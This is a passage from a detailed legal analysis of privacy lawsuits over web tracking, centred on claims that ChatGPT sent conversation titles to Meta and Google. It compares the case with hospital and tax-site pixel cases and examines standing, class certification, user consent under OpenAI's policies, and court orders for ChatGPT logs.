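Justin Hunt sued H&R Block directly, along with Meta and Google, alleging that they had been intercepting customers' data since 2015. He accused them of racketeering, wiretapping and breaching tax confidentiality, according to Top Class Actions' *H&R Block shares financial information with Meta, Google, class action claims*.

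No judge decided whether Hunt was right. In April 2024, a federal judge in California sent his claims against H&R Block to arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial. Companies often require it in their customer terms. The following month, the judge ruled that Hunt also had to arbitrate his claims against Meta and Google because they were closely connected to the ones against H&R Block. Hunt dropped the lawsuit in September 2025, according to Law360's *Hunt v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*.

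### What tax law added

Tax returns have legal protection that most financial information lacks. Section 7216 of the Internal Revenue Code makes it a crime for a tax preparer to disclose a customer's return information without authorisation. Under IRS regulations, a preparer that wants to use the information for anything beyond filing the return generally needs signed consent naming the recipient and the exact information. The regulations also set a minimum font size for the request.

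The Markup found no consent form on the tax sites that mentioned Meta or Facebook. TaxAct and H&R Block did ask customers to let sister companies use their information, but in tests the sites sent data to Facebook whether the reporters agreed or refused. Nina Olson, a former IRS official who helped develop the regulations, said that offenders could face fines or jail, although she didn't know of any criminal prosecutions.

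Section 7216 has been of limited help to the plaintiffs. In the Meta case, they argued that it set Meta's standard of care. Pitts replied that the section covers people who prepare returns or provide services connected with preparing them, and on its face does not appear to cover Meta. It may well set the standard for the tax companies, but Hunt's claims against H&R Block went to arbitration. A violation of the section could also serve as the crime that the crime-tort exception requires. Patients have tried to use HIPAA this way, but Pitts didn't have to decide in his 2024 ruling whether Section 7216 could be used like that.

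The protection also depends on who receives the information. Section 7216 applies when someone tells H&R Block their income so that it can prepare their return, but generally not when they mention the same income while asking a chatbot how to pay off a credit card. Federal law has separate privacy rules for financial institutions such as banks and lenders, but those rules don't cover every company that people ask about money. By OpenAI's count, at least 200 million people ask ChatGPT such questions each month, and most of them would need to rely on general privacy and wiretap law.

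Even a financial company's customers can struggle to sue as a group. According to Baker Donelson's *CIPA Class Certification Denied*, the court in a recent case against a national financial services company refused to certify a class because it would have needed separate proof of what the site had sent about each person, what that person had agreed to and whether they were harmed.

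## Does the comparison hold for a general-purpose chatbot?

The comparison with hospital and tax sites works well for one person whose revealing chat title reached Meta with a Facebook ID, but much less well for a class of millions, because most ChatGPT conversations aren't about anything sensitive. This affects even the wiretap counts, since a 2025 appeals court ruling prevents people from suing in federal court over web tracking that collected nothing private about them.

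| | Hospital websites | Tax websites | ChatGPT, as Couture alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent | Searches for conditions and doctors, clicks on booking and login buttons | Incomes and refunds from some sites, page titles and addresses from others | Conversation titles |
| Link to a person | Facebook cookies and IP addresses, sometimes names or hashed contact details | IP addresses and browser details, sometimes names or phone numbers | Facebook ID, Google profile ID, hashed email |
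| Is the site's subject sensitive? | Yes | Yes, where people prepare returns | Not in itself |
| Special law or duty | HIPAA and medical confidentiality | Section 7216, for tax preparers | Neither HIPAA nor section 7216 generally applies |
| Defendants | Hospitals and Meta | Meta, Google and H&R Block | OpenAI only |
| Progress | Four classes certified against Meta, mixed results against hospitals | Ten claims against Meta survived at least in part, but the judge refused to certify a class | Motion to dismiss, no reported ruling |

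The choice of defendant matters a lot. Judges let the federal claims against Meta continue without deciding whether the crime-tort exception applied. Couture sued only OpenAI, which was a party to her messages, so her federal claim is closest to the claims against individual hospitals. Many of those claims failed even though the plaintiffs could rely on HIPAA.

### Titles, page addresses and search terms

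In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that a Facebook ID and the address of the page someone was viewing were not the contents of a communication, but suggested that an address containing a search term might be. A California appeals court illustrated the difference with addresses from a hospital's website in *Doe v. Adventist Health System/West* (Law.co, 2026). One ended in "services/cancer-oncology", which showed only that somebody had opened a page the hospital wrote. Another ended in "?C=pregnancy", which showed what the visitor had searched for.

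A ChatGPT title is more like the search term. OpenAI's software writes it in response to a particular user's question, and it can be more specific than a keyword. A hypothetical title such as "Breast Lump Scan Options" suggests that the user wants a scan. The user may only be curious, so the title is weaker evidence than a click on a hospital's booking button, but stronger evidence than a visit to a public article about cancer.

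The title seems to count as contents even if OpenAI argues that the wording is its own and not part of what the user said, because the federal definition covers information about a communication's meaning, which a summary provides. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, who raised the possibility that OpenAI filters its titles, also wrote that they are essentially the same kind of data as an ordinary page title sent through a pixel, according to PPC Land. In the Adventist case, the patients' expert, Zubair Shafiq, listed page titles alongside addresses as "content information".

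The timing helps Couture less. Bloomberg Government reports that in June 2026 a federal judge let a section 631 claim against the pharmacy Express Scripts proceed, partly because the plaintiff alleged that Meta learned what he communicated before the pharmacy did. Meta could not have received a ChatGPT title before OpenAI received the question, so Couture would have to argue that Meta intercepted the title itself on its way from OpenAI to the user.

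Couture would also need to show that Meta did more than receive the title. In October 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against a patient of Eating Recovery Center because Meta had not "read" the contents of the communications while they were in transit, according to Maatman, Donoho and colleagues at the law firm Duane Morris. If Huff follows that reasoning, a diagnosis in the title would not help Couture on this point.

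### A site about everything

Unlike logging in to a patient portal, logging in to ChatGPT reveals only that someone uses a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI can fairly say that a visit to its site discloses nothing sensitive, so Couture cannot make the same argument as the class of Facebook users in the hospital litigation whose clicks revealed that they were patients.

She replies that she is not complaining about the visit. On a hospital's site, Meta can infer from the address alone that the subject is probably health, and the page title adds detail. On ChatGPT, the title reveals both the subject and the detail, so on a general-purpose site Meta gets more of its information from the title.

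Earlier rulings support her to some extent. *In re Facebook Internet Tracking* concerned browsing on websites of every kind. Facebook allegedly kept recording people's visits after they had logged out and compiled the histories into profiles for advertisers. In *Brown v. Google*, the judge refused to dismiss a suit over data that Google collected while people used the private mode of its Chrome browser, which is also a general-purpose product. However, people who switch on a private mode have signalled that they want privacy, while someone who opens an ordinary ChatGPT conversation has given no similar signal.

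Suing over tracking on a sensitive site doesn't guarantee success either. In April 2026 Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed a suit over Meta's pixel on the websites of several California food banks. People who visit a food bank's site may well be short of money, and the plaintiffs alleged that the pixel had disclosed financial and medical information. Beeler held that they had not plausibly alleged a concrete injury and that they had consented to the tracking, according to Mealey's *No Standing Found in Food Bank Data Tracking Class Action; Dismissal Granted* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Data Privacy Class Lawsuit Over Food Bank Sites* (2026) reports that she dismissed the case while acknowledging that the plaintiffs might not have consented to sharing medical and financial data.

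### What Couture loses without HIPAA

HIPAA and section 7216 do not generally cover what people tell ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore did not commit a crime under either statute by sending a title to Meta, and Couture cannot use those crimes to overcome the party exception.

Bursor & Fisher's theory about advertising profiles, taken from *Brown*, can apply even when no hospital or tax preparer is involved. But judges who require a company to have intended a crime or tort have rejected claims against hospitals even when those claims invoked HIPAA, and they are unlikely to look more favorably on a claim that rests only on general privacy law.

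HIPAA also helped the patients suing Meta overcome California's presumption that internet communications are not confidential. To overcome the same presumption in her section 632 claim, Couture will have to point to how people use ChatGPT and what OpenAI told them.

The lack of a special statute weakens the ChatGPT plaintiffs' case less under section 631 than under section 632. Even under section 632, Flo's users won without HIPAA protection, but their app was devoted to periods and pregnancy, and the verdict was against Meta.

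### *Popa* and the pet shop

A plaintiff needs a concrete injury to have standing in federal court, and a company that breaks a statute does not automatically cause one. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule to web tracking in *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation*, an opinion by Rakoff (2025). Its published rulings bind the court hearing Couture's case.

Ashley Popa browsed the website of Pet Supplies Plus, a pet shop chain. The site used Clarity, Microsoft's session-replay tool, which allegedly recorded her mouse movements and the products she looked at. Clarity could also capture a delivery address, but a screenshot in her complaint showed it hiding the street number and zip code. She sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law and for intrusion upon seclusion.

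Judge Jed Rakoff compared the tracking to a shop assistant watching customers to see which aisles are popular. Popa had identified "no embarrassing, invasive, or otherwise private information" that Clarity collected, so she lacked standing for either claim. Pennsylvania's law against this kind of interception did not by itself give her standing.

The decision is a serious problem for the Super Bowl example. Even if a football title satisfies section 631, in federal court Couture must also show a concrete injury, and disclosing an interest in an old football game looks a lot like disclosing an interest in dog food. In July 2026 a federal judge in *Lewis v. Magnite* rejected the argument that a violation of California's wiretap law is enough for standing, according to Mayer Brown's *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026).

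A dismissal for lack of standing would not mean OpenAI had acted lawfully. The standing rule comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits only the federal courts, so Couture could try to bring her California claims in state court if the one-year deadline had not passed.

Couture's allegations are stronger than Popa's. Rakoff left open the possibility that tracking could be offensive if it involved "sensitive medical or financial information", and Couture claims to have asked about her health and finances. The trial judge in *Popa* noted that Popa had not alleged Microsoft could connect the data to her identity, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Won't Face Privacy Suit Over 'Session Replay,' Court Confirms*. Couture, by contrast, alleges that Meta received users' Facebook IDs.

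Couture also has an argument about quantity, since a year of ChatGPT titles might reveal a person's worries and plans even if each title was fairly dull. Rakoff did not overrule *In re Facebook*, but explained that the court there had considered the plaintiffs' circumstances, including Facebook's practice of compiling browsing histories "no matter how sensitive" they were. That court called the result a "cradle-to-grave profile". Couture's argument would be more convincing if she could show that Meta kept the titles together, which her complaint alleges only in general terms.

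Other plaintiffs have failed because the data they complained about was even less revealing. In October 2025 a federal court in California dismissed a claim by users of Politico's news site over the collection of their device and browser types and "device fingerprints", according to Inside Privacy's *Court Applies Popa to Dismiss CIPA Pen Register Claim*. A fingerprint can identify a device but reveals nothing about its owner's interests, whereas Couture's titles reveal something about them, though perhaps not always enough.

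### The motor-vehicle ruling

ChatGPT may be more like the website of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) than a hospital's website. Drivers use the DMV site for routine business, but some apply for disabled-parking placards, which can reveal something about their health.

Drivers sued Meta over its pixel on the California DMV's website under the state's wiretap law and the federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the use of motor-vehicle records. MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Privacy Claims Over Data Collection From Motor Vehicles Site* reports that Judge Illston let the case continue at an early stage. When the drivers later tried to certify a class, Meta argued that it had never received either plaintiff's disability status and that the other data was "non-sensitive browsing activity", according to MLex's *Meta opposes class certification in Calif. DMV Pixel-tracking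 case* (2026).

The drivers replied that the collection was invasive even if it wasn't embarrassing or sensitive, according to Law360's *Meta's Data Collection From DMV Is Invasive, Calif. Drivers Say*. But in autumn 2026 the judge threw out the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing, Law360 reports. Their claims covered first names, email addresses and the identities of placard applicants, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Suit Against Meta Over Data Collection From DMV* (2026).

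This is bad for Couture in one respect, because the drivers lost even with a federal privacy statute written for exactly the kind of records they were worried about. If the judge accepted Meta's account of the evidence, the possibility that other people's placard applications had reached Meta did not help the drivers. Couture would similarly need a revealing title of her own, and could not rely on the likelihood that some other user had one.

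The plaintiff may be able to find a less trivial example easily. ChatGPT lists a user's past conversations by title, so she can check the titles it gave her chats about her health and finances, unless she has deleted them. Her lawyers could ask the court to keep the titles out of the public record. The list would not prove that Meta received the titles, but it would answer the objection that her only example is trivial. She has time to gather the rest of the evidence, because a plaintiff only has to allege standing at first. By the class-certification stage, she would have to prove it by a preponderance of the evidence, as Judge Pitts required in the tax litigation, according to Trevino.

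### Can millions of chats make one class?

Couture's proposed class is not limited to people who had sensitive conversations. A court that decides sensitivity chat by chat could face millions of separate questions, but if it treats every chat as sensitive, the class includes people who asked only about football.

*Magnite* shows the danger of the first approach. Magnite runs an advertising platform, and its cookies collected search terms, clicks and locations from people visiting other companies' sites. Two people sued and proposed two California classes and a nationwide one. The judge refused to certify any of them, partly because the plaintiffs had not explained how the court could assess everyone's privacy injury together. Mayer Brown notes that they also had no evidence that Magnite collected identifying information. Couture has some such evidence, but her class's data also varies, which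 raises the same problem.

Users differ in their circumstances as well as their data. Baker Donelson describes a July 2026 case against PetMed Express in which a Florida judge found that the named plaintiffs lacked standing, after it emerged that they had freely shared the same information publicly. OpenAI could ask whether a user whose title mentioned a divorce had already announced it on Facebook. In *Brown*, the judge refused in 2022 to certify a class seeking damages because users differed in what they knew about Google's tracking.

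The best precedent for Couture is the Adventist decision, which a California state appeals court issued four days after *Magnite*. According to Horvitz & Levy, the court held that lawyers could use common evidence to show whether trackers had received the contents of patients' communications. Patients who had filled in a health questionnaire could sue together because every submission generated a link to a report, and the trackers sent those links to Meta and Google. The court also treated it as a common question whether their automated processing counted as "viewing" medical information.

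But the court did not let patients who had used the hospital's portal sue as a class under California's medical confidentiality law, because the page addresses varied and each one might or might not have contained medical information. It did let the same patients pursue their wiretap claim as a class, because they had all sent the same kind of login data.

For ChatGPT, the decision suggests that a court could rule for everyone at once on whether conversation titles are contents, but not on whether they were sensitive. The ruling on contents would be enough for Couture's section 631 claim in a state court. In a federal court, sensitivity would still matter because, under *Popa*, it affects standing.

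The second approach, which treats the whole category of conversations as sensitive, has worked when the subject was narrow. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Calls Class Treatment in Health Data Pixel Suit Improper* (2026), a lawyer for the patients suing Meta argued at a June 2026 hearing that all of them reasonably expected their healthcare providers not to share health information linked to their identities. Orrick certified the classes that October. The Northern District of California (2025) had also certified two classes in the Flo case. Every member of those classes had used a health service, but the conversations in Couture's class have no such common subject.

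Her lawyers could propose a narrower class, and the May complaint reserves the right to change the definition. They could include only Facebook users who had at least one title containing a word from a fixed list of medical, financial and legal terms. Software could search for the words, but it would make mistakes. A search for "cancer" would find "Cancer Horoscope This Week" and miss "Low-Cost Scan Options".

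Some mistakes would be tolerable. Mayer Brown points to *Olean*, a 2022 price-fixing case in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a class even though the defendants' expert argued that the plaintiffs' model failed to show any effect on 28% of purchases. The judge in *Magnite* accepted that a class can contain uninjured people, unless the individual inquiries needed to find them outweigh the common questions. Supreme Court Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued for a stricter rule that would keep uninjured people out of federal damages classes.

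### The best answer for each side

Couture's best answer is that a private conversation deserves protection whatever it is about. The Restatement of Torts, the summary of the common law that Rakoff used in *Popa*, gives tapping someone's telephone as an example of intrusion. The listener is liable for the intrusion even if he never repeats what he heard. If a ChatGPT conversation is like a phone call, a user who asked about football suffered the same kind of injury as one who asked about a tumour, and a judge would not have to sort the chats by sensitivity.

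*Popa* itself provides some support for this. Rakoff discussed *Jones v. Ford*, a 2023 case in which drivers alleged that their cars had downloaded and permanently stored all their text messages. The Ninth Circuit found that the drivers had standing, and Rakoff treated that decision as compatible with his own. His account of *Jones* does not depend on what any particular message said. Couture can argue that conversations with ChatGPT are closer to text messages than to browsing in a pet shop.

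OpenAI's best answer is that Meta allegedly received only titles a few words long, not the conversations themselves. The only title in the May complaint is "Super Bowl 2005 Winner". The cars in *Jones*, by contrast, copied entire messages. OpenAI could concede that many chats are deeply private and still argue that most titles disclose no more than the name of a product someone viewed in a shop. It could add that nobody has shown what Meta learned about Couture.

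On the evidence so far, OpenAI has the stronger argument for the class as a whole. The comparison with text messages would be very hard to reject if the trackers had copied full prompts, but a judge could reasonably see a title as closer to a page address. However, an individual user with a title about an HIV test or a bankruptcy could point to the sensitive information that Popa and the California drivers lacked. That user would have a stronger claim than someone who had only read an article on a hospital's website.

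## Did ChatGPT users agree to the disclosure?

A user who agreed to let Meta and Google have her chat titles would probably lose, even if one mentioned an HIV test. OpenAI argues that Couture agreed because she accepted its terms and privacy policy. OpenAI told users in the policy that their prompts could go to outside companies. But it also promised that those companies would use the data only in their work for OpenAI, and until 30 April 2026 it denied sharing personal data for targeted advertising. If Meta and Google used the titles for their own advertising, as Couture claims, she did not agree to that. There is no public report of Judge Huff ruling on the question.

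### OpenAI's argument

In July, OpenAI argued that Couture had accepted the policy by creating an account and entering prompts, according to Drecksler's *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026). In August, it wrote, "All of plaintiff's claims are barred because she consented", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). OpenAI said its terms and policy "expressly inform users" that third parties may receive information about their use of ChatGPT, including prompts. Shopifreaks reports that OpenAI also said the policy makes no exception for health or budgeting.

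According to MLex, OpenAI also relied on the terms of Facebook and Google, both of which Couture admits using. She had to mention her accounts to show that the two companies could identify her, and OpenAI now uses those accounts to argue that she had agreed to the companies' data collection too.

Couture's consent matters most for the California wiretap counts, because those laws require it. Her consent would still weaken her crime-tort argument on the federal count, because the disclosure would hardly be an invasion of privacy if she had agreed to it.

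### The policy before and after 30 April 2026

Couture's chats span 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI changed its privacy policy during that time. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2025), dated 27 June, includes a section for residents of US states. Its wording closely matches the US policy that OpenAI replaced on 30 April 2026, which WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* quotes at length. American users in 2025 therefore probably had much the same text. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May, keeps the main changes from April.

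| Version | Who may receive personal data | What OpenAI wrote about targeted advertising |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Vendors and service providers, including "web analytics services" | It did not use personal data for this |
| Early 2026, until 30 April | The same, with "marketing service providers" added to the list | It did not use personal data for this |
| From 30 April 2026 | Vendors, service providers and "select marketing partners who are not service providers" | It may share "limited data" for this, and users can opt out |

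The April policy was OpenAI's first explicit statement that it shares user information with outside marketing partners, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). The Super Bowl title allegedly went to Meta and Google on 28 April, two days before that policy. For that transmission and all those in 2025, OpenAI has to rely on the older wording.

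The new wording doesn't help OpenAI much with later chats either. OpenAI announced the change in an email to users on 30 April, which said, according to WIRED, "Your conversations with ChatGPT are private and are not shared with marketing partners." OpenAI repeats this assurance on a help page, which lists what the partners do receive, such as cookie IDs, IP addresses, hashed email addresses and whether someone has visited a page about an OpenAI product. The list doesn't include conversation titles, but Bekos and colleagues recorded ChatGPT sending titles to Meta in tests between 6 and 20 May.

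OpenAI would have a weak argument if it answered that a title is not a conversation, because the title summarises the conversation and OpenAI's own defence is that users agreed to the disclosure of their prompts.

Assurances like these can lead to separate claims if they are false. In June 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California let customers of Arby's and other restaurant chains pursue fraud and invasion-of-privacy claims over promises in cookie banners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arby’s, Dunkin’ Customers Advance Privacy Suit Over Web Tracking* (2026). Couture's May complaint has no fraud count, but her lawyers could use the April email as evidence of what users reasonably expected.

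The option to turn off marketing sharing is weak evidence that users consented to it. WIRED found the setting already on in the two free accounts it tested and off in the two paid ones. Users who never opened the setting made no choice about it. OpenAI also seems to have added the setting with the April policy, too late to affect most of the period Couture is suing over.

### Were Meta and Google "vendors"?

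OpenAI has a fair case that its list of services covers Google Analytics. The list includes web analytics, and a site can use Google's tool only to count visits and see which pages people open. The Meta Pixel is harder to fit under the list because its main purpose is to measure and target advertising. "Marketing service providers" might cover it, but the June 2025 list doesn't include those words.

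How the two companies used the data matters more than what OpenAI called them. OpenAI promised in 2025 that vendors would handle personal data "only in the course of performing their duties to us". Meta was performing such a duty if it used a title only to work out whether an OpenAI advertisement had succeeded. But if it added the title to someone's profile to help other companies sell them things, it was working for itself, which OpenAI had told users vendors wouldn't do.

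Couture alleges that Meta and Google used the data for themselves. She has little evidence of this, but OpenAI can't disprove it by citing its own policy. OpenAI's contracts with the two companies, and the settings it chose for their tools, would be better evidence, but a judge would not normally weigh them on a motion to dismiss.

The same facts could decide the section 631 claim. Some California judges treat a vendor that cannot use a website's data for its own purposes as an extension of the website, like a tape recorder, rather than as an eavesdropper. OpenAI would have good defences on both consent and eavesdropping if it can show that Meta and Google were restricted in this way, and weaker ones if it can't.

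The vendor label has also been a problem since April. OpenAI now distinguishes service providers from marketing partners and uses the partners to promote its products on platforms such as Instagram, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*. Meta owns Instagram, so it is probably one of the marketing partners. OpenAI would have to argue that Meta was a vendor when it received the titles and a marketing partner when it received other data.

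The phrase "vendors and service providers" fits the other ChatGPT privacy lawsuit better. Law360 reports that the users who sued in September allege that outside companies review millions of chats. OpenAI's 2025 list includes "support and safety monitoring services", so a user who read it might have guessed that some outsiders would see conversations, but would have had much less reason to guess that Facebook's owner would.

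### What a reasonable user would have understood

Agreeing to one use of data doesn't mean agreeing to every use. Courts ask whether a reasonable user who read the company's disclosures would have understood that they were agreeing to the particular practice at issue. The company normally has to prove consent.

The Ninth Circuit applied this test in *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), a suit by people who used Google's Chrome browser without syncing it to a Google account. Google relied on its general privacy policy, which described the data collection. But in a notice specific to Chrome, Google had said the browser would not send it users' stored personal information unless they turned on syncing. The trial judge ruled for Google. The appeals court revived the case, holding that the judge should have asked how an ordinary user would understand the documents together.

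Huff must follow that precedent, and the facts of the two cases are quite similar. OpenAI relies on a broad statement about sharing data, but Couture can point to narrower promises that seem to rule out the disclosure she alleges.

In the privacy policy that applied in 2025, OpenAI classified prompts as "Content" and Content as personal data. Further down, it said it may disclose personal data to vendors, including web analytics services. OpenAI is right that prompts are covered, and this makes its policy more specific than the Meta policies that Judge Orrick found too general in the hospital litigation. But the sentence after the vendor disclosure limited vendors to working for OpenAI, and near the end OpenAI denied sharing data for advertising across different companies' sites. These limits would have left a user who read the whole policy less worried about advertisers than one who stopped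 halfway.

OpenAI may have named the recipients in its cookie policy, which lists Google Analytics and Meta-related cookies on chatgpt.com, according to p4sc4l's *When a user communicated with ChatGPT*. That would help OpenAI show that users could have known Meta's code was on the site. But cookie lists are long and technical, and most people don't infer from a Meta cookie that Meta also receives a summary of what they just asked.

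### Consent to share health information

OpenAI argues that its policy covers prompts about illness because it covers all prompts and makes no exception for health. But judges in the tracking cases have often reasoned that general wording may not be enough to get permission to share something as private as a diagnosis, and that the company should have made it clear that health information was included.

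The most useful recent example is Jonathan Lynch's suit against the pharmacy Express Scripts. On 17 June 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ruled that Lynch had sufficiently alleged that Meta collected his health-related information without consent, according to Bloomberg Government. The pharmacy had asked her to dismiss the federal and California wiretap claims, arguing that users had consented. She refused to the extent that they concerned the interception of personal health information, according to Mealey's *Judge Partly Denies Online Pharmacy's Motion To Dismiss Wiretap, CIPA Claims* (2026).

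That qualification suggests that consent can cover only some of the data a website shares. The distinction is fairly easy to apply on a pharmacy's site, where a message about a prescription is plainly health information, but on ChatGPT a judge would have to apply it title by title. The judge might find that Couture consented to the disclosure of "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" but not of a title about a tumour. This gives her another reason to produce a sensitive title of her own.

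Judge Beeler dismissed the suit over food bank websites partly on consent grounds. *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (Inside Class Actions, 2026) concludes from the ruling that consent arguments based on privacy policies "remain viable" on a motion to dismiss. But Beeler's reservation about medical and financial data suggests that she and Martínez-Olguín may not disagree much about the law.

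Facebook's and Google's terms raise the same difficulty, since Meta's general policies failed to persuade Orrick and Pitts in the hospital and tax cases.

OpenAI has given users conflicting advice about sensitive information. Its help article *The ChatGPT home page* recommends that they not share any. This warning is less useful to OpenAI's defence than it sounds, because it appears in an answer about using chats to train models and has nothing to do with advertising. Users would also find it hard to follow while asking ChatGPT health questions, which OpenAI's own publications encourage them to do.

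The policy has one special rule for sensitive data. In both the 2025 and 2026 versions, OpenAI promises not to process it to infer characteristics about people. WIRED noticed that the promise had disappeared from the policy the day after the April update. OpenAI called the removal a mistake and put a similar sentence back. The promise doesn't define "sensitive", and it covers OpenAI's own processing, so it wouldn't necessarily stop Meta from drawing inferences. Still, a user who read it could reasonably have thought that nobody would profile them based on their illnesses.

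### Did users see the terms at all?

All of this assumes that users had a fair chance to read the documents. California courts distinguish four ways of agreeing to terms online, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* explains:

- **Browsewrap:** the user supposedly agrees just by visiting the site.
- **Sign-in wrap:** a notice near a button tells the user that signing up or continuing means agreeing.
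- **Clickwrap:** the user has to click "I agree" or something similar.
- **Scrollwrap:** the user has to scroll through the full terms before clicking.

Courts seldom enforce browsewrap and usually enforce clickwrap and scrollwrap. With sign-in wrap, the result often depends on small details of the page's design.

Austin Skaggs sued xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, the day after Couture sued OpenAI, making much the same allegations under the same laws. xAI asked the court to move the case to Texas, because its terms require users to sue there. In August 2026, Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused, holding that Skaggs had never received adequate notice of the terms. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026) describes the two screens she examined.

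The sign-up page had buttons for signing up with X, email, Apple or Google. Below the buttons, it had a line for people who already had an account, then empty space, and a grey notice about the terms at the very bottom, with the links in white. xAI called the notice "a prominent banner". Freeman thought that a new user would stop reading at the line about existing accounts, since it didn't apply to them, and that white links in light grey text were hard to notice.

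Grok's chat screen was no better. xAI argued that Skaggs agreed to the terms again every time he sent a query, because a notice on the page said so. But the query box was in the top third of the screen and the notice was at the bottom, with nothing between them to draw the eye down. The links weren't underlined either.

Freeman did agree with xAI that someone using a service as Skaggs did should expect it to have terms. Skaggs had chosen to create an account he didn't need and had used it repeatedly to discuss his health and finances. This reasoning could hurt Couture, because the more she stresses how much she confided in ChatGPT, the easier it is for OpenAI to say that she should have looked for its terms. But Skaggs still won, because expecting terms doesn't make up for a notice that is hard to see.

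In *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls xAI's design "clearly deficient" under current law but easy to fix, and he expects an appeal. Freeman's ruling doesn't bind Huff. It concerned where Skaggs could sue and did not decide whether he had consented to any disclosure of his chats.

### ChatGPT's own notice

According to a similar notice at the bottom of ChatGPT's home page, users who message the chatbot "agree to our Terms and have read our Privacy Policy". Frankfurt Kurnit points out that someone could send a question without noticing this, which makes the notice little better than browsewrap. However, the word "Terms" is underlined, unlike the links on Grok's chat screen, and Freeman stressed that small design differences can change the result.

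The wording of ChatGPT's notice may be a bigger problem for OpenAI than its position. OpenAI asks users to agree only to its terms and treats its privacy policy as something they have read, whereas Grok users were asked to agree to both. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024) adds that the policy "does not form part of these Terms". So, going by the wording of those terms, a user who accepted them did not accept the policy's passage about vendors that OpenAI relies on in court.

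OpenAI can still argue consent, because people can consent to an interception without signing a contract about it. For example, someone who hears that a call is being recorded and keeps talking has consented. But OpenAI needs to show that users had real notice of the disclosure, not just that they agreed to the terms.

OpenAI has a better chance with people who created accounts, as it says Couture did. Most people expect to accept some conditions when they sign up. If Couture had to tick a box next to a link to the policy, Freeman's objections to Grok's screen would mostly not apply. Press accounts of OpenAI's motions don't describe the screen Couture saw or give the date she signed up. If she opened her account before 2025, OpenAI would also have to explain how she learned of later changes to the policy.

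People who use ChatGPT without an account may get no notice except the one on the chat page, so they probably have the best argument that they never agreed to anything. But they may also have had less to complain about, because in the IMDEA researchers' tests, titles went to Google only when a free user was logged in.

OpenAI's terms also contain an arbitration clause and a class-action waiver, and Frankfurt Kurnit expected their enforceability to determine whether the case could continue as a class action. Press accounts of the two motions to dismiss don't mention arbitration. OpenAI may have reasons for not raising it, but a company that keeps asking a judge to rule on the merits can lose the right to demand arbitration later.

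### Consent across the whole class

If Huff rejects the consent defence for now, OpenAI can raise it again when Couture asks to represent a class. Some users never signed up, and the rest signed up on different dates, perhaps through different screens. A few may have read the policy closely, and others may have opted out of marketing after April. OpenAI could argue that the court would need to ask each user what they knew, as Google successfully argued in *Brown*.

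Couture would answer that OpenAI gave everyone standard documents, and that the test is what a reasonable user would have understood from them. A court could then decide the question once for each version of the policy or sign-up screen, without questioning millions of people. That approach would work best for promises OpenAI made to everyone in the same words, such as its 2025 statement that it did not share personal data for targeted advertising.

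## How have courts treated the privacy of AI conversations in other cases?

No reported ruling settles whether a chatbot company may pass its users' conversations to advertisers. Judges have more often decided whether prosecutors or the opposing side in a lawsuit can obtain chats, and they have usually allowed it. In New York, one judge let publishers suing OpenAI have 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and another let prosecutors read a defendant's chats with Claude. Neither ruling makes it lawful for an outside company to listen in on users' chats, but OpenAI can use some of the reasoning against Couture.

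### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

The *New York Times*, other publishers and a group of authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. The publishers asked for records of real conversations to check whether ChatGPT had been repeating their articles to users. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these records. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and then agreed to 20 million, the number OpenAI had offered.

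The two sides then disagreed about how much of the sample the publishers could see. The publishers wanted all 20 million conversations, while OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only those related to the publishers' work. The publishers estimated that these made up between 0.001% and 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations.

In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the publishers in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample of chat logs. OpenAI would first remove names and other identifying details. Only the publishers' lawyers and expert analysts could see the logs, and a protective order barred them from using the data commercially, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025).

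OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overturn the order. In its first objection, OpenAI (2025) wrote that people use ChatGPT for "highly personal or sensitive purposes", such as writing an intimate letter, asking about their immigration status or managing their money. It argued that removing names does not make such conversations harmless, because an account of an illness is still private even if the reader can't tell whose it is.

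A reader can sometimes identify a user from records that don't include names. In 2006, AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two *New York Times* reporters identified one woman from her searches.

OpenAI also relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. A trial judge had ordered the defendants in a securities case to hand over thousands of wiretapped conversations. The appeals court held that the judge should have limited the order to relevant conversations, and that a protective order was not enough to safeguard the innocent people on the calls.

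In its second brief, OpenAI (2025) added that the court had refused to make the *Times* hand over its own chats with OpenAI's models. OpenAI argued that people outside the lawsuit deserved at least as much protection as a newspaper that had chosen to sue.

### Why OpenAI's privacy argument failed

Wang considered the unrelated chats relevant because of OpenAI's defence. OpenAI says its copying is fair use, partly because people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the publishers' work, and ordinary conversations are evidence of whether that is true. OpenAI offered to prove this claim with software that sorts conversations by topic, so that nobody would have to read them, and complained that Wang had ignored the offer.

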